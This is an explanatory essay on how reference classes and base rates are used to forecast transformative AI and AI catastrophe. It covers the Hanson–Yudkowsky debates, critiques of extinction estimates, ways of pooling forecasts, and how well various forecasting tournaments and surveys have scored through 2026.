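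Even the evidence against high risks may be weaker than it looks. If an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it, so anyone counting will find that *k* is zero, whatever the risk was.

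## Can a reference class be chosen without choosing the answer?

The same record of economic growth can make another tenfold speed-up this century look very unlikely or quite possible, depending on whether we count in years or in doublings of the economy. Anyone who already has an opinion about AI can find a reference class that supports it. Yudkowsky calls the resulting argument "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing its own class and neither can show that the other's is wrong.

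### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this for years. In a 2005 mailing-list message, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky wrote that an outside view needs past cases that are almost independent draws from the same distribution, like rolls of one die. He thought no past situation was that similar to the arrival of AI, so there was no outside view of when it would come. He added that people tend to pick their analogies after deciding what the answer should be. Hanson objected that the article they were discussing did not ask for nearly independent draws.

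Their longest exchange was in 2008, on a blog they shared. Hanson had extended his series of growth modes back to animal brains, which made four jumps, and concluded that another might be overdue. Yudkowsky answered in *The Outside View’s Domain* with a parable about Plato, who had argued that death is the opposite of life just as sleep is the opposite of waking. Plato reasoned that because sleepers wake, the dead must come back to life, and their souls must exist in Hades in the meantime. Yudkowsky imagined him defending this argument with the research that favours the outside view.

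That November, Yudkowsky (2008) described in *The Weak Inside View* when he thought each method works. Engineers could calculate the path of the first moon rocket before its launch because they could predict each part precisely. People planning an essay or a building do better to look at past ones, because the causes are much the same each time and planners are too optimistic. But when the causes change, looking at the past only leads to disputes over which cases are similar. He thought the best we can do then is to reason about the mechanism and draw loose conclusions, without numbers, where nearly all the arguments support the same conclusion.

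Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which human engineers have kept going. Someone who extends that trend to a time when machines think a million times faster than those engineers is assuming that the engineers' speed doesn't matter. Yudkowsky was confident that progress would speed up, but would not say by how much.

Hanson gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that his own series of growth jumps would not continue roughly as before. In *Setting the Stage*, his summary of the dispute, he wrote that he and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, and that historical trends were suggestive but not strong evidence. Their largest disagreement was over whether a single program would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance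 below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. So the two used their reference classes mostly to argue about how AI would arrive, and much less about whether it would.

Hanson also denied relying on surface similarities. He argued that which features matter depends on the purpose. A hammer's volume and mass matter to someone carrying it around, while its texture and colour matter to someone hanging it on a wall. To predict growth, he preferred economists' categories, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades.

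Yudkowsky replied that there are two ways to predict that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. We can note that he is human and that other humans who drank it died, or we can work out what the poison does to the junctions between nerves and muscles. The second way would work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock. He also thought that grouping farming, industry and AI as "growth jumps" already relied on a theory of what causes growth, so an inside view came first.

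In *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), Hanson denied having claimed that there was one true analogy and said he wanted only a weak prior from the data. He argued that dozens of influences on growth had come and gone over the last few million years, but growth had jumped only three times. One more influence, such as an AI that could redesign itself, was therefore unlikely to cause a fourth jump unless there was reason to think it unusually powerful.

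Neither method led to a good prediction of the route to AI. Hanson expected simulated human brains to come first and Yudkowsky expected hand-written programs, but companies built today's leading systems by training neural networks. On the main disagreement, the record so far favours Hanson, because several companies have advanced over years with similar systems and no single project has suddenly pulled away. But in AI Impacts' later *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued, partly from an outside view, that AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks far too late. In 2008 he had thought AI was more likely than not to arrive within a century. He favoured the outside view both times, so the method does not determine the answer even for one person.

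### The outside view as a way to end an argument

Yudkowsky makes a more general complaint in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), which begins with a case in which the outside view works. A student planned to finish three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early, and finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. The student now plans to finish the next one 8 days early. We should predict that it will be finished about 1 day early, and we can reasonably refuse to hear why this time will be different, because we have many past cases that resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other.

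He then shows how easily people can find classes for a self-improving AI:

| Class | Past cases | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs that a new world is coming | Religious prophecies, such as the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel | Nothing will happen |
| Jumps in economic growth | Farming and industry | The whole economy will speed up |
| Changes in how design happens | The origin of life, and the shift from evolution to human designers | A break with everything before |

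After the event, people could say which class it resembled, but that doesn't help them forecast it. Yudkowsky thought people search for a class that supports a conclusion they have already reached, then cite the research on the outside view as though it had tested their choice. That research covered tasks such as homework and Christmas shopping.

Hanson objected in the comments that he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never tried to end the conversation. Another commenter pointed out that predicting that someone's evidence will be weak is not the same as refusing to hear it. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson did not usually end the conversation, but maintained that Hanson had done so in a 2008 post by treating any reason AI might be an exception as an excuse.

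By 2021, people were using "outside view" to mean much more than counting past cases. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) listed the practices he remembered people calling by that name in hundreds of conversations.

| Practice | What the forecaster does |
|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Counts how often an event happened in similar cases |
| Trend extrapolation | Extends a past trend, such as the growth of world output |
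| Combining methods | Averages several methods, with weights chosen by intuition |
| Bias correction | Moves an estimate to make up for a suspected bias |
| Deference | Follows expert surveys, markets or conventional wisdom |
| Distrust of weirdness | Marks down a claim that sounds like science fiction |
| Priors | Starts from a low probability, which may come from intuition alone |

Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class. Cotra's biological anchors appeared both on his list of things people called "outside view" and on his list of things they called "inside view". Evidence from building projects and forecasting tournaments supports counting similar cases, and he thought people were using the good reputation of that method to justify practices nobody had tested. Someone who said that AGI soon was "unlikely on the outside view" might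 have a dataset, or might just find the idea strange. He proposed that people drop both phrases and name the practice they mean.

He also distinguished reference classes from analogies, which need fewer cases and weaker similarities. By that standard, the few past jumps in growth are an analogy, as are most other classes that forecasters use for transformative AI.

One reviewer of the essay thought that people misuse many useful words and that asking what they mean would be enough. Another saw a real difference between looking at patterns and looking at mechanisms, and kept the terms for that distinction. Kokotajlo called the milder advice sensible but stood by his own. In practice the two pieces of advice differ little, since the useful step is to ask which cases the forecaster counted. If the forecaster counted none, the evidence for reference class forecasting does not apply.

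### Does extinction by AI have any class?

Yudkowsky objected that AI has too many reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argued that human extinction caused by AI has no usable one. They treat the usefulness of a reference class as a matter of degree. Past tosses are an excellent guide to a coin. A car insurer's estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is accurate enough for insurance. Political crises are harder to predict, and extinction by AI is even further from any precedent. In their view, we can learn nothing from extinct animals, the industrial revolution or accidents that killed many people about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

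A good theory can sometimes replace a reference class. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI. Without one, forecasters have to rely on their own judgement, and in a 2022 tournament the higher estimates from AI experts were at least a hundred times the lower ones from superforecasters.

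They object to governments relying on such forecasts, not to people making them. A government that restricts what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and a forecaster's unexplained number does not provide that justification.

### What a track record can show

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions is no evidence of skill with very rare events. They support this with a thought experiment in which two forecasters, F and G, answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many questions it would take to be 95% sure that F has the better score.

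Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. F and G differ only on the 1% of questions where the true probability is below 1%, and the expected gap on those questions is on the order of 0.01. Averaged over all questions, the gap is on the order of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Luck makes the average score over *N* questions vary by about √(0.1/*N*). With 100 million questions, this variation is about 0.00003, well below the gap. Under the Brier rule, which squares the error, the gap is about 0.000001, and about a trillion questions are needed.

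These figures assume that F and G answer different questions, and most of the noise comes from one of them getting luckier questions. If both answer the same questions, that noise disappears, because their scores are identical wherever the true probability is above 1%. About 110,000 questions are then enough, and only the 1,100 or so with a true probability below 1% matter. Larger errors take fewer questions to detect. If someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 separate events that actually have a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none will happen, but if 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none would.

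Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they conclude that a habit of overestimating rare events is "simply empirically undetectable". Several hundred independent questions about rare events would be enough to detect a large overestimate. Existing track records are a poor guide mainly because few people have asked such questions. According to *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022), the organisers of the IARPA tournaments asked a little over 400 questions in four years, and chose ones about events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Even a good record on rare events such as plane crashes would be weak evidence of skill at forecasting extinction by AI.

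Tetlock and colleagues were replying to Nassim Taleb, who studies extreme events and had dismissed their research on superforecasters as a "masquerade". They concede part of his criticism. They expect the benefits of training forecasters to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and say that nobody has tested how quickly. Taleb (2023) adds that yes-or-no forecasts leave out how large an event will be. A change that makes large events less common can also make them larger, so being good at predicting whether losses will pass some threshold doesn't help predict how far past it they will go. Someone who predicts the number of AI accidents well might have no idea how bad the worst one could be.

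### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Tetlock found comparison classes for a Greek exit from the euro, and thinks forecasters can also find them for events like the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring. Mellers and colleagues showed that people can improve their forecasts of one-off political events. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks unique events cannot have probabilities, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that. They accept forecasts of political events and argue that extinction by AI is far more unusual, which seems right.

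Others defend giving numerical probabilities even where no reference class is good. A probability is clearer than "unlikely", which readers interpret very differently, and changes in it can also be useful. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine was 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February, though some news outlets had predicted during those weeks that it would not. This example supports tracking a probability when warning signs are likely to appear, as troops did at the border, but it helps less with an AI catastrophe that gives no warning.

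The strongest reply is that people who refuse to estimate a risk still act as though they had. Tetlock and colleagues make this point against those who demand extreme caution, because without some judgement of probability, anybody with a frightening story could block genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator. The point applies equally to those who would do nothing. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion and would cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. The rule pays for itself if the chance of the catastrophe is more than 0.1%, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is treating the chance as lower than that.

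Narayanan and Kapoor make judgements of this kind themselves. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. When a commenter on their essay asked why policies should not also have to help if the risk is high, they answered that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for a democracy, but it gives no reason to think the risk is low.

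### Arrival and catastrophe

The charge is much weaker against forecasts of when AI will arrive, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say. They think forecasters can usefully predict AI milestones, such as results on particular tests or effects on the economy, because these are neither unique nor rare. Someone with a good record on past milestones is therefore more likely to be right about the next ones.

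The problem of rare events also mostly disappears, because few people now think that the chance of transformative AI in the next decade or two is one in a million. The current disagreement is between figures like 8% and 50%, and a handful of results can distinguish between them. Suppose one forecaster gives 8% to each of five independent milestones and another gives 50%. If none of the five happens, that result is about 21 times as likely if the first forecaster is right. If all five happen, it is nearly 10,000 times as likely if the second is right.

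For milestones, the difficulty is in how they are defined. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, with parity defined by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but thought that exam results were weak evidence of whether AI could replace workers. A forecast of transformative AI has to infer an effect on the whole economy from tests like these, and no forecaster has a track record of making that inference.

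The probability of an AI catastrophe is the chance that transformative AI arrives multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. Past inventions, trends in computation and resolved milestones all bear on the first number. There is much less evidence about the second, and the estimates that Freitas-Groff derived from reference classes depended mostly on how one chose and averaged the classes. Doubts about the second number are no reason to dismiss the first, and good evidence that transformative AI will arrive soon does little to settle how dangerous it will be.

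### Fix the question before the class

Some disputes over reference classes arise because people are answering different questions. Hanson's class of growth jumps suits a question about how fast the world economy will grow, while Yudkowsky wanted to know what a single AI could do after rewriting itself. A forecaster who first writes down the event, the date and the definition can rule out some classes immediately. For example, the spread of electricity does not help predict when AGI will arrive.

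The question should also state what people are assumed to do in response. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. If we were sure to deflect it, the chance of extinction would be about zero, but we would still need to deflect it. For asteroids, we can forecast what happens if nobody intervenes. That baseline hardly makes sense for AI, which exists only because people build it, and whose developers work on controlling it because customers want products that follow instructions.

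It also helps to decide which cases belong in the class before calculating the rate, so that the result cannot influence the choice. Neither precaution helps in choosing between two classes that suit the same question equally well. Davidson's four classes all concern the difficulty of AGI, yet they gave him a wide range of first-trial probabilities.

### Match the process

Reference classes work best when their cases share causes with the event being forecast, not just surface similarities, as Muehlhauser (2013) argued in *Model Combination and Adjustment*. The evidence for this approach is strongest for ordinary projects. For example, British transport planners improved their budgets by looking at earlier transport projects, which went over budget for much the same reasons.

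*The Outside View isn’t magic* argues that we can stop arguing over reference classes once we have a model that explains the cases. If a government rewards schools for better test results, we can predict that the results will rise more than the children's learning does, because schools have ways to raise scores without teaching more. That explanation also shows which earlier reforms were similar.

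Superforecasters face the same choice with everyday questions. In *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), the superforecaster David Manheim describes trying to predict the price of Tesla shares six months ahead. The shares had traded between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year but now cost $1,800, so their own history was a poor reference class. All shares, or all car companies, would have been worse. For questions like this he used the prices of options, which are contracts whose value depends on how far traders expect a share to move. He recalls that this easily beat colleagues who built their own models from past prices. He had used a theory of how markets work to decide which numbers to look at.

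Manheim concludes that reference classes depend on models of the world. A demographer estimating how long Kim Jong Un will live would look at North Korean men, whose life expectancy is 68, and a political scientist would look at dictators. To choose between these classes, we need a view about what is likely to kill him. If that is right, picking a class by matching the process still requires the inside view, and a forecaster who doesn't know what produces transformative AI can't pick a class that way.

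Muehlhauser's own example shows how far understanding a mechanism can help a forecaster. For decades, the speed at which chips carried out instructions one after another rose steadily, through several changes of technology. Around 2004 it stopped rising because of problems with energy use and heat that engineers understood. One commenter suspected hindsight, so Muehlhauser had a researcher check the industry's old forecasts. The industry had identified the problem well in advance, with accurate dates. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted that speeds would stall, since someone might have found a solution, and the industry kept publishing projections that were far too high until 2007. Engineers understood the mechanism well enough to identify the obstacle, but not to tell whether anyone would overcome it, which is mostly what AGI forecasters need to know.

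### Test the class on milestones

A forecaster can also test each class by comparing what it would have predicted with what has happened since. Cotra used image classification as a reference class for all algorithms, and it failed this test because algorithms improved much faster than it suggested. Roodman's growth model predicted past growth poorly.

When reference classes give probabilities for milestones, seeing which milestones happen can change how much weight each class deserves. Suppose one class gives each of five independent milestones a 20% chance by a certain date and another gives each 60%. If four of the five happen, that outcome is (0.6/0.2)⁴ × (0.4/0.8), or about 40, times as likely under the second class. If the classes began with equal weight, the first would now have about 2% and the second about 98%.

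That calculation treats the milestones as independent. If all four happened because companies spent more on training, they are closer to one success, which is only three times as likely under the bold class, and the weights become 25% and 75%. The milestones also have to be relevant to transformative AI, since a class could predict test scores perfectly and still be wrong about how soon AI will transform the economy. Scoring past predictions is a well-established way to find good forecasters, but nobody has shown that a class that does well on milestones also does well on events decades away, and there has not been time to find out.

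### Use several classes, and pool them

For hard cases, Muehlhauser advises using several reference classes, weighting each by its relevance, and then adjusting the result with whatever else one knows about the case. For example, a visitor to San Francisco choosing a restaurant might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own usual taste in food. He also suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that somebody chose it. Manheim likewise recommends consulting many classes. But neither gives a rule for setting the weights, and one reader of Manheim's essay offered $100 to anyone who could find one. Another reader pointed out that the number of possible classes has no obvious limit, so the few that come to mind are a biased selection.

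Even with equal weights, the result depends on how we average. Suppose three classes put the chance of transformative AI by some date at 1%, 8% and 50%. The ordinary, or arithmetic, mean is

(1% + 8% + 50%) / 3 = 19.7%

The alternative is to convert each probability to odds, multiply them and take the cube root, which gives the geometric mean of the odds:

(1/99 × 8/92 × 50/50)^(1/3) = 0.096, or a probability of 8.7%

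| Method | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 19.7% | One of the classes is right, and each is equally likely to be the one |
| Geometric mean of odds | 8.7% | All three are noisy estimates of one probability, and are as likely to be too low as too high by a given factor in the odds |

Nearly 17 of the 19.7 percentage points come from the 50% class, so the arithmetic mean mostly reflects a one-in-three chance that this class is right.

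The two methods also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose we see evidence that is nine times as likely if transformative AI will arrive by that date as it would be otherwise. The geometric mean gives 46% whether we revise the three estimates before pooling them or revise the pooled estimate. The arithmetic mean gives 69% if we revise the pooled estimate, but only 47% if we revise the three estimates and average them with equal weights. The correct figure is 69%, because the evidence was most probable under the 50% class and should also raise that class's weight from 33% to 65%. A forecaster who uses the arithmetic mean therefore has to revise the weights as well as the estimates.

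Neither mean corrects for overlap between classes. Adding a fourth class that uses the same data as the 50% class and also gives 50% provides no new evidence, but it raises the arithmetic mean to 27% and the geometric mean to 15%.

The evidence for pooling comes mainly from combining different people's forecasts. *Book Review* (2016), a review of *Superforecasting* on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes how the Good Judgment Project averaged the forecasts of its best volunteers and then made the result slightly more extreme. This adjustment makes sense when sixty people are each confident for partly different reasons, because together they know more than any one of them, but not when one forecaster has drawn three reference classes from the same few books of economic history. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that even combining different people's forecasts would help with AI risk, since the forecasters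 may all share the same bias.

A commenter on Muehlhauser's post describes 2011 machine learning tests by Monteith and colleagues, in which the standard Bayesian way of averaging models did worse than cruder methods because it assumed that exactly one model was correct. A version that allowed for mixtures of models did better than both. It is quite possible that none of the reference classes for transformative AI is right either. But the researchers could learn the best mixture from many examples with known answers, and nobody has those for transformative AI.

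Without such examples, publishing the separate estimates and their weights alongside the pooled figure is more honest, because readers can then check what the pooled figure implies. For instance, someone who thinks one of the three classes is right but still settles on 8.7% must be giving the class that yields 50% less than a one-in-six chance of being right.

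## What do forecasters do in practice, and how accurate have they been?

Forecasters seldom publish the reference classes they used or how much weight they gave each one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* is an exception. In this interview, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains how he went from the wording of a question to a final number. The question came from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which since mid-2025 has collected regular forecasts from more than 330 experts on AI, economics and policy, from 60 superforecasters, and from members of the public.

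### One forecast from start to finish

LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven problems. Mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

Mayland first checked the rules for the question. LEAP counted a problem as solved only when Clay said so, and Clay requires publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. A solution would therefore have to be published by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027, and Clay had taken seven years to recognize the proof of the Poincaré conjecture. So Mayland could put the probability for 2027 close to zero without considering AI.

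Next he looked for a base rate. The interviewer suggested one solution in the 25 years since the prizes were announced. Mayland replied that the problems were much older than the prizes. The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, date from 1822. He reckoned that the seven problems were about 100 years old on average and that mathematicians had solved one. He did not turn this into a probability, but at a steady rate of one solution in 100 years, the chance of another within five years is about 5%. At one in 25 years, it is about 18%. Both figures include solutions found with or without AI.

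Mayland then adjusted his estimate. He did not know how much AI's scores on mathematical tests mattered, because the prize problems need deep thought over long periods. He gave most weight to a remark that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made at the start of 2025, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype. He also thought there was a good chance of very powerful AI by 2040. Finally, he did a pre-mortem, imagining that his forecast had been wrong and working out why, and concluded that he was more likely to have been too cautious than too bold.

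Mayland's answers were 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. To get from 5% to 40%, a forecaster needs evidence about 13 times as likely if AI will solve a problem by 2030 as if it won't. Mayland started from a low base rate and raised his estimate mostly because of his opinion of a remark by one executive, Hassabis. The median LEAP expert gave 20.4% for 2030 and the median superforecaster 20.5%. Mayland was surprised that they had not given the remark more weight, though he thought some of them had probably never seen it.

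### What happened in 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem three days earlier. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations can break down in finite time, and a computer-checkable version of it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem* (2026), the system took about 88 hours and was using 10,000 AI agents by the final stage. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed all 17 million lines of the proof the next day, using several proof-checking programs.

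Hassabis had pointed to around mid-2026, and press reports had named Navier–Stokes as the likely problem. Mayland was right to take the remark seriously, although a different company did it first.

On LEAP's wording, however, AI has still not solved any of these problems. Clay has yet to decide what to do about the Riemann prize, and its president says the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. Mayland's 2% for 2027 will almost certainly score well. If Clay takes as long as it did over the Poincaré conjecture, the 2030 question will also close as "no", and people who said 20% will score better than Mayland, who said 40%. LEAP's 20% was a forecast about a committee's decision as well as about AI, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the chance that AI would solve one of these problems by 2030.

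The base rates were poor predictors because they came from a century in which only people worked on the problems, and because using them meant treating the seven problems as interchangeable, which specialists did not do. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer says everyone agreed that Navier–Stokes would be the next to fall. Forecasters were also slow to revise their view of the other problems. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that a week before the proof appeared, two months after the OpenAI result, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

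### The 2022 tournament

A single forecast can be lucky. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran in 2022, is a better test because 169 experts and superforecasters answered the same 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

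| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

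The same improvement in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so they are not four separate failures. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If they were as closely linked as the figures allow, the chance would be 2.3%. The experts' figures imply 1 in 500 and 8.6% under the same two assumptions. Whatever link is assumed for both groups, the superforecasters' figures imply the lower chance.

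Superforecasters were too optimistic about two climate technologies, so their errors can't all be explained by a habit of starting from base rates that makes them too cautious about new technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

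Caution explains the gap between the two groups. Superforecasters expected less change than experts on AI, hydrogen and carbon capture, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on the other two. Caution could also explain why both groups underestimated progress in AI, but not why both overestimated progress in climate technology. A likelier cause is the comparison they had in mind. Solar panels and batteries became much cheaper over many years as factories turned out millions of identical units, and someone who put hydrogen plants in the same class would expect a similar fall in cost. Someone who judged language models by the slower progress of earlier AI would expect too little improvement. This is a guess about what the forecasters were thinking, but it would explain both errors.

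Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

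The tournament became best known for its estimates of extinction. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For extinction from any cause, the figures were 1% and 6%. The experts did better on the four AI questions, but that is not a strong reason to trust their higher figure, because the institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The AI questions also test views about how fast AI improves, which is only part of the risk. If the results persuaded a superforecaster to double the probability that dangerous AI arrives this century, but not to change their estimate of the danger it would pose, the 0.38% would become 0.76%, still only about a quarter of the experts' figure. Rare outcomes are also hard to score, as the dispute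 over Narayanan and Kapoor's argument showed.

### Rates of events and rates of change

Most of the base rates considered so far are rates of events, such as how many conjectures mathematicians prove in a year. A rate of change describes how fast some quantity moves. Mayland used one for another LEAP question, about the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would provide. The institute put it at 0.27% for the end of 2024. Mayland judged that it was doubling every year:

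0.27% × 2³ = 2.2% in 2027

0.27% × 2⁶ = 17.3% in 2030

The median expert forecast was 7.3% of all trips for 2027, which requires the share to triple every year (0.27% × 3³). Tripling could not continue through 2030, because the share would then reach 197% (0.27% × 3⁶). The experts forecast about 20% for 2030, so they must have expected rapid growth followed by a sharp slowdown. Mayland expected city-by-city regulation to slow the cars' spread from the start.

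Extending a trend is also a kind of reference class forecasting. The class is earlier stretches of the same trend, and the forecaster assumes the next stretch will resemble them. Unlike Davidson's count of failed years, this method takes account of how fast AI is improving. The stretches also tend to share causes, since the same companies are doing much the same things as last year. But the forecaster still has to choose how much of the past to include, and whether to expect the trend to speed up or slow down.

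Forecasts of METR's time horizon show how much this can matter. LEAP asked about the length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. When a LEAP survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. By the end of the year, the median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

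Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means a doubling about every seven months. The 4.5-month doubling time that Lifland and Jurkovic had used a year earlier would have given a forecast of about 5.5 hours. At one doubling every seven months, the horizon would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert on the panel forecast 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. The experts may have expected progress to slow, or eight hours may simply have seemed like a lot for a machine.

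### A year of forecasts, scored

Epoch AI scored 421 people's predictions of what would happen by the end of 2025, collected in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Most respondents were fairly new to the field. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so as a group they expected much faster progress than the participants in the 2022 tournament.

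| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
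| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with Cybench the main exception. Epoch AI reviewed the forecasters' reasons and found that some had not extended the past trend on Cybench and said only that the tasks were hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores for hacking.

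The forecasters' largest error was on revenue. This was partly because the survey used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. With the correct end-of-year figure, the companies' total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to grow two- to threefold in a year, which would give at most $19.2 billion from that base, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even with the right data, a forecaster would have needed to expect much faster growth than seemed reasonable at the time.

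People who expected human-level machines before 2030 scored slightly worse on benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but the difference was not significant. Someone can predict benchmarks well and still think that benchmarks are weak evidence of when AI will replace workers. One year of accurate benchmark forecasts therefore does little to help us choose between the dates.

### Todd's review

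*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts were closer but still expected slower progress than occurred, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Assuming that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen would have worked well. Flyvbjerg adjusts forecasts for building projects in the same way.

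In August 2025, Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030, which was bolder than most of the panel. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Almost nobody foresaw the progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054.

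Todd blames two errors for the slow forecasts. One was placing many of them halfway between the old trend and the new one, because benchmark progress had sped up in 2024 and Todd did not know whether the faster trend would last. If one of the two trends holds, a forecast in the middle will be wrong. On METR's time horizon, the slower doubling time gave 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and the faster one gave 5.5. Someone who thinks the two equally likely should give a probability for each value, because "about 4.5 hours" doesn't show that the trends give different results.

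The other error was to assume that benchmark scores rise by the same number of points in each period. At low scores, growth is often closer to a constant multiple, so going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months reaches 32% in two years. A forecaster who sees only the first doubling and assumes a gain of two points every six months would expect 10%.

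Todd was a bullish forecaster and is scoring a period of unusually fast progress, which makes bullish forecasters look better. Anyone who expected a huge effect on employment in those 18 months would have been wrong, and Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little visible effect on GDP or jobs. Todd's own median forecast for the revenue of the leading AI companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may also prove too high. Still, several forecasts were so far off that almost anyone scoring them would count them as misses.

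### When the wording changes the question

People often quote a forecast as if it answered a simpler question than the one forecasters were given. Clay's rules created one such mismatch. Another tournament question, due to resolve in 2030, is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, but these estimates depend on what Bostrom will say as well as on what AI will do.

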